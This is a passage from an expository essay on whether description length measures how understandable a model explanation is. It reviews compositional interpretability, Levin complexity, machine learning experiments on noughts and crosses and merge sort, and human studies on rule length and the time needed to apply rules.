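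Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on what its reader wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and they extend it to the choice of how to measure precision. In the two-part code, the reader therefore affects both L(H) and L(D|H), since the reader's purpose determines which exceptions count.

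The length is still meaningful, because we can find out whether a particular reader knows what a fork is and can use the word correctly. But to compute the length in bits, we would need a complete list of the reader's concepts and the number of bits each one takes, and nobody has such a list.

Conditional complexity also ignores the work of getting from y to x, which is a defect in a measure meant for people. Suppose y contains the axioms of a mathematical theory and a theorem that follows from them. A short program can print the theorem's shortest proof by checking every string in order of length until it finds one. The proof's complexity given what the reader knows is therefore only a few hundred or a few thousand bits, even if the proof fills a book and took centuries to find. Counting in the reader's concepts corrects for vocabulary, but we also need to limit how much computation the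 reader may do between reading and understanding.

### Concepts that have no word

A network may also use concepts that people lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. The paper suggests that AlphaGo had recognised some general pattern on the board that people hadn't thought of and still haven't identified.

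One proposal is to invent new words for such concepts. Its proponents answer the objection that existing words are enough by saying that those words could describe any concept, but often only at great length. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

A new word makes an explanation shorter without necessarily making it clearer, as Hewitt and colleagues recognise when they distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. The count therefore has to include the bits needed to teach the word. In the loan example, "matched" takes 20 bits to define and saves 15 bits each time we use it, so it shortens the explanation overall from the second use. Nobody knows how long the definition would be for a concept as hard as AlphaGo's. It may still be short enough for people to learn, since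 four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

Familiar words can mislead as well. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word for Gemma, a small language model, and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they asked for an answer of the kind the new word named, Gemma's answer was a single sentence. When they asked for synonyms of the word, its answers included "lack". The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because they influence the model but are unintuitive to people. Few people would guess that "lack" stood for "answer in one sentence". But the word is short and common, so counting words, or even bits under a code based on ordinary English, would rate it as an excellent explanation.

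Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the extreme case an alien concept, one that matters to the model's computation but that nobody can translate into human terms. Its length in human language is undefined rather than large, so searching for shorter explanations would not help.

### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis and colleagues give the most detailed answer to these difficulties. They define a good explanation in terms of human language, but measure description length on the network, where they can compute it in bits.

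They describe a model at two levels. The syntax is a diagram of boxes and wires showing the model's parts and how they connect. The semantics is what each box computes, such as multiplying its inputs by a particular weight matrix. An explanation translates both into a set of human-interpretable terms, which they call H (here a language, whereas in the two-part code H is a hypothesis). A researcher can describe a part from its place in the diagram or from what it computes, and the framework requires the two descriptions to agree. Without that requirement, a researcher could label two identical boxes "animal detector" and "colour detector" because they sit in different places.

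The agreement still allows useless explanations, since "a mathematical function" correctly describes every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require a minimum level of faithfulness. The description of each part must be enough to rebuild what that part computes, within a tolerance the user chooses. The user also chooses the inputs for measuring the error, which may be natural or come from experiments that interfere with the network. Rebuilding every part exactly also rebuilds the whole, though small errors in many parts can add up. The best explanation is the least complex one that meets the faithfulness requirement.

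To measure that complexity directly, one would have to ask people. Gauderis and colleagues instead prove an upper bound:

length of the explanation ≤ representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

The first term still covers the boxes and their wiring. The second term, the difficulty of relating the boxes to human concepts, becomes the number of bits needed to state the method that translates what the boxes compute into H. The idea behind the proof is that anyone who has the wiring, the boxes and the translation method can work out the explanation, so these three together are one way of writing it down.

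The practical step, compressive refinement, is to redraw the diagram so that it computes the same function, exactly or nearly, with a lower representation complexity. The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and outputs one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
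|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared layer feeds both the animal and the colour output | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The colour output reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The version with separate pathways is the shortest, and it also looks the easiest to explain. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the change. This is true of the step from the shared layer to separate pathways, which removes both weights and a wire and so saves bits however many each one takes. But if a box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the one large matrix would be the shortest, at 2,288 bits, against 2,320 for the separate pathways. So even in this small example, the choice of code can decide whether taking the model apart counts as an improvement.

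The parsimony criterion requires compression to save at least as much representation complexity as it adds in interpretation complexity. A refinement meets it exactly when it doesn't raise the upper bound. Separating the pathways saves 80 bits, so it passes if the new parts take at most 80 bits more to translate into human terms than the old ones. Gauderis and colleagues state that the separation doesn't make translation harder. That is plausible, because the colour output no longer depends on anything to do with animals, but they don't measure it. They also say a refinement could fail by replacing parts that correspond simply and linearly to human concepts with fewer parts that don't.

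### What the guarantee depends on

According to the paper's abstract, compressing the syntax under this criterion "theoretically guarantees more concise, human-aligned explanations". But the criterion concerns an upper bound on the explanation's length, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. The bound could fall from 1,000 bits to 800 while the explanation grows from 300 bits to 400.

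The bound also assumes that whoever receives the parts and the translation method can carry out the translation, however much computation it takes. The bound holds for Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, but it may not hold for a length in a reader's own words, just as knowing the axioms doesn't mean knowing the proofs. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing capacity and is a poor model of people. They suggest that future work could use "epiplexity", a recent measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

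The proof that compression always passes the criterion requires a "comonotonic" code, in which a decomposition at least as short as another is also at least as easy to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues recommend building such a code by giving shorter lengths to the kinds of structure we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. But decompositions of the same length must then be equally easy to interpret, since each is at least as short as the other. Under a code that uses 8 bits per weight, every network with the same wiring and number of weights has the same length, whether its parts detect cats or something people have no word for. Such a code is comonotonic only if all these networks are equally easy to understand, and Gauderis and colleagues say that the code in their own example isn't comonotonic.

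Gauderis and colleagues expect a suitable code to exist because of explanatory optimism, a conjecture from an earlier paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Ayonrinde is an author of both papers. In its strong form, the conjecture holds that everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence is human-understandable, provided that it belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". Gauderis and colleagues draw on the weak form, which replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They also leave it to others to define the complexity classes, to say what "most" of a model's behaviour means, and to prove or refute the conjecture.

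Gauderis and colleagues say their theorems don't assume the conjecture is true. They argue that if it is false for some network, compression with a comonotonic code will fail too, and the failure will reveal the problem. But this works only if the code is comonotonic. A researcher who merely hopes that sparse parts are understandable, and builds the code on that hope, could compress a network very well into sparse parts that nobody understands, and the bit count would still indicate success.

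They also need the diagram to stay manageable as the boxes get simpler. For this they rely on a result from approximation theory called compositional sparsity. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth but still allows millions of parts, and the theorem doesn't address whether people have concepts for them.

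The paper reports no experiments on any of these assumptions. It cites work by others as evidence that compression tends to produce interpretable parts, including parameter decomposition and methods related to sparse autoencoders. The comonotonic condition is at least testable, because it concerns only the order of decompositions, not their exact interpretation complexity in bits. Researchers could take pairs of decompositions of one network, compute which in each pair is shorter, then have people learn both and predict what the parts do. If people often did better with the longer one, the code would be ordering decompositions incorrectly for those people.

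## Is a short rule set easy to apply?

A reader may know every concept in an explanation and still find it hard to use. "Play the move that minimax search selects" is a complete strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Minimax search means working through every way the game could continue, assuming both players choose their best moves. There are 255,168 possible games from the empty board, so someone who played through one every second would need almost three days to choose an opening move.

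We could instead write a table that gives the best move in each of the 4,520 positions where the game isn't over. At 50 positions a page it would fill about 90 pages, but a player would only have to find the current position and read off the move. The minimax rule is far shorter than the table but takes far more work to apply.

### Adding running time to length

Better writing can't always solve this problem, because some things have no description that is both short and quick to use. Such things have high logical depth, a measure the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is a small allowance fixed in advance.

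A sequence that repeats 0001 is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is almost certainly shallow too, because the shortest program that prints it just copies it out. A table of perfect chess moves is probably deep. A minimax program that would compute it fits on a few pages, but no existing computer could finish running it, and nobody knows a much faster program of similar length.

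Logical depth keeps length and time apart. The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined them in one number. Levin's complexity of an object is the smallest value of

length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p in steps)

over all programs p that output the object. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. The program that copies the object out sets an upper limit, which leaves only finitely many programs and running times to try.

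The logarithm suits someone who has to find the program by trial and error. There are 2ᴸ strings of L bits, and running each for t steps takes 2ᴸ × t steps in total, which is 2 to the power L + log₂ t. The formula works badly for readers. Suppose the minimax rule takes 1,000 bits and the table takes 18,000, at about 4 bits per move. If we count each imagined game as one step, the 255,168 games add only 18 bits to the minimax rule, so it still scores as far simpler than the table. But a player with ten seconds per move would choose the table. Readers also have to learn an explanation only once, but they have to carry out its steps again for every case.

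Software that minimises length alone can produce slow rules. Inductive logic programming (ILP) systems learn logic programs, which are lists of if-then clauses, from examples. Most ILP systems minimise only the length of the program's text, according to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022). Given two programs for sorting numbers, such as insertion sort and the faster quick sort, these systems select the shorter one even if it runs more slowly. Metagol_O avoids this by also minimising a user-defined measure of the work the program does, such as the number of comparisons.

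### Some questions take longer to answer than others

Using an explanation can mean more than predicting an output. A refused applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have secured the loan. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give yes-or-no verdicts, and belong to three classes:

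- decision diagrams, which include decision trees;
- perceptrons, which say yes if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold;
- multilayer perceptrons, which are a standard kind of neural network.

Running any of these models on one application is fast, but some questions about the verdict are not.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the verdict? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
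| Do these particular inputs guarantee the verdict? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. For the other entries, no known method is fast in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

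In a perceptron, each input changes the sum by its own weight, regardless of the other inputs, so we can find the smallest change that reverses an output by ranking the inputs by how much they support it and flipping them in that order until the output changes. In a multilayer neural network, one input's effect can depend on all the others, so the best pair to flip may include neither of the two inputs that look most important individually. Answering the same question about two models can therefore take very different amounts of time, even if their descriptions are equally long. Within one class of model, the time still grows with the model's size.

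The number of layers matters too. Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision and an unproved assumption of complexity theory holds. Their method requires a gap that wide, so it doesn't show whether the question is harder for 10 layers than for 6.

Barceló and colleagues call a class of models more interpretable if such questions are easier to answer about it, but don't claim this is the right definition. The ranking depends on the question, since perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on the third row of the table and worse on the fourth. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single verdicts to the overall logic of a model. All these results concern the worst case for a computer as models grow. A person with a ten-node decision tree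 can find the smallest guaranteeing set by eye, although the general problem is NP-complete.

### Michie's human window

In 1982 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a "human window" of comprehension. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) traces the window's limits to how much the brain can compute and how much it can store. The brain can't store the 90-page table or compute a minimax search.

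In the 1980s, chess experts struggled to understand the decision trees that programs had learned for endgames. A later inductive logic programming system limited each definition to seven clauses, give or take two, which matches a well-known estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold. This limits how much a reader has to remember, but applying a seven-clause definition can still require a very long calculation.

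In 1988 Michie sorted learning systems into three classes. A weak system improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong system also states what it has learned in symbols that people can understand. An ultra-strong system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better themselves. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo in the weak class. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question, because experimenters can check whether people use the lesson correctly.

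The criterion can miss good explanations. Experts may already have a perfect score and be unable to improve, so an explanation that passes with novices may fail with experts. People may also understand an explanation and reject it. Baskar and colleagues describe a senior radiologist who read a system's reasons for classifying an X-ray as "not Covid" and objected that the reasons left out a cloudy area in the right upper lobe of the lung. Baskar and colleagues count the objection as evidence that the radiologist understood the reasons.

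Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, reported the first experiment to meet Michie's criterion. Their participants failed to learn a relational concept (one about how things are connected, such as "grandparent") from examples alone, but could correctly apply the definition that an ILP system had learned. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. The experiment compared having a definition with having none, so it doesn't show whether a shorter definition would have helped more.

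### Measuring the work

To predict when a machine's rules will help people, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's window into two numerical limits, one on the size of the rules and one on the work of applying them. They define the explanatory effect of a rule set as

average accuracy of people who study the explanation − average accuracy of people who study only examples,

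where both groups answer new questions. The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

They measure the work of following the rules by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind. A noughts-and-crosses board takes 10 symbols, 9 for the squares and 1 for the label that marks them as a board. In one of their examples, X can complete the middle column, and finding that move takes 34 symbols.

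| Step | What the player keeps in mind | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a move | the word "move" (1), the current board (10), an unknown next board (1) | 12 |
| Find one | the word "move" (1), the current board (10), the next board (10) | 21 |
| Finish | "true" | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

Ai and colleagues call this total the cognitive cost and describe it as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, although it is the length of one particular written-out calculation and involves no search for a shortest program. Cognitive cost is therefore also a description length, but of the calculation instead of the rule, and it depends on notation and vocabulary just as the rule's length does.

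The effect of vocabulary is clear from two ILP systems. MIGO learned to play noughts and crosses from two basic concepts, making a legal move and recognising a win. MIPlain had a third concept, the number of pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose remaining square is empty. Both systems learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. For a win in two moves, their rules amount to this:

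- MIGO: make a move after which your opponent can't win immediately and, whatever the reply, you can win on your next turn.
- MIPlain: make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.

If five squares are empty, a player who follows MIGO's rule may have to imagine 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 continuations. A player who follows MIPlain's rule looks at the five possible next boards and counts pairs. Yet MIGO's complete program is shorter. It has six clauses, while MIPlain's has eight, not counting a definition of "pair". Ai and colleagues report that MIPlain's program has a lower cognitive cost than MIGO's for wins in two or three moves and the same cost for wins in one.

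Part of the reduction arises because they count each basic concept as a single step and ignore the work it involves. Checking that X has two pairs takes 13 symbols, although the player may have to inspect all eight lines on the board. MIPlain's rule is probably still easier to apply, since inspecting eight lines on five boards takes less effort than imagining 60 continuations. But anyone could make the cognitive cost of a strategy tiny by adding "winning move" to the list of basic concepts.

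The size limit starts from the assumption that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules. In these ILP systems, a clause is a template with slots for concepts. Suppose there are m templates and p concepts, and each template has one slot for the conclusion and at most j for conditions. Then there are at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. If everyone in a group can take in at most n clauses, the largest search the group can manage covers

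B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

rule sets. For MIPlain, Ai and colleagues use m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so a limit of four clauses gives 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million rule sets. Identifying one of these takes 20 bits, which is 5 bits per clause. The limit on search is therefore equivalent to a cap on description length.

Ai and colleagues call these two limits together the cognitive window. They conjecture that an explanation harms its readers if learning it requires a search larger than B, and that it helps only if its cognitive cost is lower than that of a solution using the fewest basic concepts, which here is MIGO's.

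### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues ran three trials with noughts and crosses itself. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations had no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the pupils had more information than they could handle.

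They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories that share a resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

All participants first learned the rules of the game and what a pair is. They then chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. Next they practised on nine positions by choosing between two moves and finding out which was right. One group also saw text and pictures, adapted from MIPlain's rules, that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

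The main analysis covers 58 crowdworkers with middling scores before training, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

| Positions | Clauses in MIPlain's rule | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | no benefit from explanations |
| Win in two moves | 2 | the group with explanations did better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | 7 | the score of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005) |

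The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. A test on nine students from the University of Bamberg, seven in one group and two in the other, was too small to support a conclusion.

Ai and colleagues think the explanations did harm on three-move wins because participants learned only part of the rule. This is plausible because the rule begins with a move that gives the player exactly one pair, and someone who remembers only that part will often choose a move that makes a pair but doesn't lead to a win.

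The statistics are less decisive than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people who studied an explanation outside the window did significantly worse than people who learned unaided, which is how the paper defines harm. But in the results, the p-value of 0.005 accompanies a fall in the taught group's own score. The evidence of benefit is also weak. Its p-value is 0.028, and a strict correction for testing three kinds of position would require a value below about 0.017.

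A more serious problem with the size limit is that Ai and colleagues didn't choose n before the trial. They estimated it from what participants wrote about three-move wins, which suggested a limit of two clauses for crowdworkers and four for students. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, so they counted the harm on those positions as confirmation that rules above the limit do harm. The crowdworkers who wrote the answers were a different subsample from the 58, but they took part in the same experiment and wrote about the same kind of position. The trial also included only three rules, of one, two and seven clauses, so any limit from two to six would have fitted equally well.

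These rules also differ in how much calculation they require. A player has to look further ahead to win in three moves than in two, and the positions are harder, so the trial can't separate the effect of a long rule from the effect of a long calculation. It also can't show whether the concept of a pair helped, because both groups learned that concept and neither studied MIGO's rules. Teaching one group MIGO's rules and another MIPlain's would be a better test, since MIGO's program is shorter but takes more work to apply.

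The second half of the conjecture depends on a null result. MIPlain's rule saves no work on one-move wins, so Ai and colleagues predicted that explaining it wouldn't help. They found no significant benefit and recorded the hypothesis as confirmed. But a comparison of two groups of 29 could easily fail to detect a moderate benefit, and an immediate win may be so easy to spot that no explanation could help much.

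### What the players could say

Another 30 crowdworkers and 13 students wrote down the strategy behind some of their moves. Ai and colleagues graded each statement from 0 to 4 by comparing it with MIPlain's rule, and counted grades 3 and 4 as high quality. For a win in two moves, "This move gives me a pair" gets a 1, while "This move gives me two attacks and prevents the opponent from getting a pair" gets a 3.

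Adding up the results for all groups gives the following totals.

| Positions | Moves with a high-quality statement | Moves with a lower-quality statement |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 31 of 32 correct | 12 of 38 correct |
| Win in two moves | 11 of 13 correct | 44 of 89 correct |
| Win in three moves | none | 49 of 86 correct |

Participants who could state the strategy well usually chose the right move. Explanations seem to have helped people state the strategy for two-move wins. Participants who had seen explanations gave 11 high-quality statements out of 60, and the others gave 2 out of 42. But nine of the 11 came from a group of only nine students.

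Nobody gave a high-quality statement for a three-move win, yet more than half of the moves they were asked to explain were correct. The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that were wrong or that participants had hesitated over. Some participants may have had tacit knowledge, which they could use but not put into words. The grading may also have missed some good strategies, since a player who won by a sound method unlike MIPlain's could get a low grade. The longer rule was also harder to describe completely, because it involves four counts of pairs, while the rule for two-move wins involves two.

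### Shorter lessons, and lessons in a different order

A later trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long explanations of how to choose the most informative first test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test rules out about half the possible faults whatever the result. One group read brief explanations by experts, a second read wordier ones that language models had written from ILP rules, and a third read none. Among the 144 participants analysed, explanations made no significant difference on circuits or on two related tasks.

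An exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first test question found that those given brief explanations did better on circuits than those given wordy explanations or none. The wordy explanations gave no advantage over having none. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the wordy explanations higher in quality. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference in learning to the complexity of the wordy explanations. That may be right, but the two sets of explanations also differed in content and authorship, and subgroup results like this need a new trial to confirm them.

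If people can take in only a few clauses at a time, it may help to teach a complicated method in stages. The 2022 study by Ai and colleagues tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants sorted fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before they practised sorting, and others practised sorting first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that Metagol_O had learned.

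The analysis covers 79 of the 124 crowdworkers, chosen for their middling scores on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting afterwards (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

Ai and colleagues argue that learning to merge first leaves a smaller search for a way to sort. Metagol_O's sorting program has three clauses and draws on eight concepts if merging is already available, compared with five clauses and six concepts if it isn't. Multiplying the number of clauses by log₂ of the number of concepts, as their formula does up to a constant factor, gives 9 bits for learners who can merge and about 13 for those who can't. But defining merging takes another three clauses, so if we counted the whole lesson, the version without merging would be shorter, with five clauses instead of six. Nor could we use that count to predict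 any effect of order, because both orders contained the same material.

Timing might explain the result instead. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned merging first had just practised sorting. The others had studied merging after sorting and may have forgotten some of what they had learned about sorting. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out, but they also found changes in strategy, which they don't attribute to recall alone.

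To identify these strategies, the researchers matched each participant's weighings to 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort during practice and nine did in the test. Among the 20 who learned merging first with explanations, the number using something like quick sort rose from seven to 13. Merge sort and quick sort both divide the problem into smaller parts. Among the 19 people who learned sorting first without explanations, the number using insertion sort, which doesn't divide the problem, rose from seven to 18. People who used quick sort scored higher than those in their group who used other strategies, but people who used merge sort didn't.

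## What happens when people are given shorter and longer rules?

In the Island Game trial, the longer rules also required more calculation. Other researchers have come closer to varying length alone. Some measured how easily people learn a rule from examples, some measured how quickly and accurately people apply a rule they have in front of them, and some asked which of two explanations people find better. Length affects each of these differently.

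### Learning a rule from examples

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins reported experiments in which people learned to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features with two values each, such as black or white, triangle or circle, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose a group of four, which fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which role. The researchers numbered these types I to VI. People guessed each object's group and were then told whether they were right. They made the fewest mistakes on type I, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI was the hardest.

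In 2000 another psychologist, Jacob Feldman, used description length to explain this order. For each type, he looked for a short formula that defines the group using only "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times features appear in it. He tested 41 logically distinct kinds of category, some with four features, and reported that difficulty was proportional to the length of the shortest formula.

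| Type | Example of a group | Difficulty | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Merged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | everything black | easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | black triangles and white circles | second | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | large black objects and small triangles | third to fifth | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | anything with at least two of black, triangular and large | third to fifth | 6 | 5 | 3 |
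| V | everything black, but with the large white triangle in place of the large black one | third to fifth | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | anything with exactly one or all three of black, triangular and large | hardest | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty very well. However, as Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006, some of the formulas weren't the shortest possible. The type III group in the table can be described as "large and black, or small and triangular", which mentions four features rather than six. The true minimum lengths fit the difficulty of these six types less well than Feldman's did. Types II and III tie, although people find type III harder, and types III, IV and V differ, although people find them about equally hard.

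People may not find the shortest formula either, but the theory would then need to specify which formulas they do find, and length alone can't determine that. The fit also depends on the vocabulary. Adding a symbol for "exclusive or" would cut type VI from ten mentions to three, making the hardest type shorter than types III and IV.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird proposed in 2011 that people build mental models of the cases that belong to the group, rather than storing a formula, and merge cases when a feature makes no difference. For example, the large black triangle and the large black circle become "large and black". The last column of the table counts the cases that remain after merging. This count is also the same for types II and III, so we can't use the six types to choose between the two theories, but Goodwin and Johnson-Laird argue that theirs explains the wider evidence better.

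The number of cases is a kind of description length, measured in a code that allows only lists of features joined by "and", with "or" between the lists, where each list adds one unit. The dispute is therefore partly about which code people use. Either way, people learn the more compressible categories more easily, which is the best evidence that description length is related to human understanding.

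But these participants had to discover the rule themselves. Type VI, like the relational concepts in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, is easy enough to apply once someone has stated the rule. Readers of an explanation usually don't have to discover the rule, because a researcher has already written it down.

### The time it takes to apply a rule

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave people written rules about the diets and medicines of invented aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One line might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and another might specify what a windy alien eats at the weekend. Participants saw a set of rules, a recommendation and some observations about an alien, and had to say whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules.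 The researchers recruited 600 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of 452. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by much the same team, reports a larger version of the study with 900 recruits, of whom 367 remained. Besides the earlier task, participants had to make a recommendation themselves and say whether changing one observation would change whether a given recommendation was right.

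Both studies varied four kinds of length:

- the number of lines, from 2 to 10;
- the number of terms in each line's conclusion, which was 2 or 5;
- the number of newly defined concepts, from 1 to 5;
- how often the same condition came up in different lines.

They also compared two ways of presenting a new concept, either naming and defining it on a separate line or spelling out its conditions wherever it came up in the rules. The table gives the estimated extra seconds for participants who answered correctly.

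| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food | Narayanan and colleagues: medicine | Lage and colleagues: food | Lage and colleagues: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
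| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Every change made people slower, but not all of these estimates are reliable. After correction for the number of tests, the slowdowns from new concepts and from naming them remain clear in both domains of both studies. The slowdown from extra lines remains clear in both domains of the first study but only one domain of the second. The later paper's text identifies that domain as food, but its table of p-values suggests medicine. Repetition has a clear effect in only one domain of one study.

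So a count of lines would treat a definition and an ordinary rule as equal, although an extra concept slowed Lage and colleagues' participants about five times as much as an extra line. This is probably because participants could skim the lines that didn't apply, but had to work out every new concept, since the experimenters made each one necessary for the answer. On this reading, the larger delay came from executing the rules rather than searching through them.

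The researchers expected named concepts to save time, because they break a complicated rule into simpler pieces. Instead, people were faster when the rules spelled the conditions out. This doesn't necessarily show that a more compressed explanation can be slower to use, because the named versions may not have been more compressed. Suppose a concept has two conditions and the rules use it twice. Spelling out the conditions each time takes four mentions. Naming the concept takes five, because the definition mentions both conditions and the name, and the rules then use the name twice. A test of compression would need concepts that are longer or that recur more often, so that defining them makes the rules shorter overall.

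The names were also arbitrary. For example, "windy" meant coughing or checking the news. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes simulated a program faster when it used intermediate concepts they recognised. A definition may therefore slow readers down mainly when its name means nothing to them.

Layout can matter as much as length. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) used 18 rules for predicting the risk of an invented disease from the levels of eight minerals. Some participants saw the rules as lines of text. Others saw the same text in a grid with one column per mineral, so that all the conditions on calcium, for instance, were in the same column. Two further groups saw grids in which small graphics replaced or accompanied the words. The researchers analysed data from 303 crowdworkers, each of whom used only one version.

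Readers of the plain list took just over 40 seconds on average to predict the risk for a patient with given mineral levels. Readers of the text grid took about 18 seconds less, and readers of the graphical grid saved hardly any more than that. When asked instead what high-risk patients have in common, readers of the text grid saved about 7 seconds and readers of the graphical grid about 11. Accuracy was high and nearly the same across versions. The list and the text grid contain the same rules in the same words, so any encoding that ignores layout gives them the same length. Yet on the first task the text grid saved about twice as much time as removing eight lines would, based on Lage and colleagues' results.

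The minerals in this experiment replaced more familiar features. The rules in a pilot study were about diabetes and used features such as age and body mass index, so people could answer by intuition and pay little attention to the rules. The alien experiments, too, only show how length affects people who have to read the rules. Someone who knows the subject may skip most of them and then fail to notice where the model departs from common sense.

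### When length causes mistakes

Length affected accuracy much less than it affected time. In the study by Lage and colleagues, no kind of length clearly affected accuracy. In the earlier study, only two effects on accuracy remained significant after correction, both in the medical domain. Accuracy fell as the number of lines increased and rose as the number of new concepts increased. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, though they say their experiments can't confirm this.

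The type of question mattered more. Participants in the later study were worse at saying what a change to an observation would do than at making a recommendation. Their odds of being right were between about a fifth and two-thirds as high, depending on the experiment. So two people with the same rules can differ in how reliably they use them if they are answering different questions.

Long rules may still do harm, despite these results. The researchers told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, set no deadline, and excluded more than half of the later study's recruits, mostly for failing practice questions. The remaining participants could make up for a longer explanation by spending more time on it. A doctor at a bedside may not have that time and could make errors as a result.

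Other studies did find that people made more mistakes with larger models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reviews a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people with larger models gave less accurate answers, took longer and felt less confident. The relationship was weaker in parts of that study, and Fürnkranz and colleagues note that it doesn't report whether participants knew anything about the subject. They also cite a later experiment by Piltaver and colleagues that found a clear relationship between a decision tree's complexity and how well people could use it.

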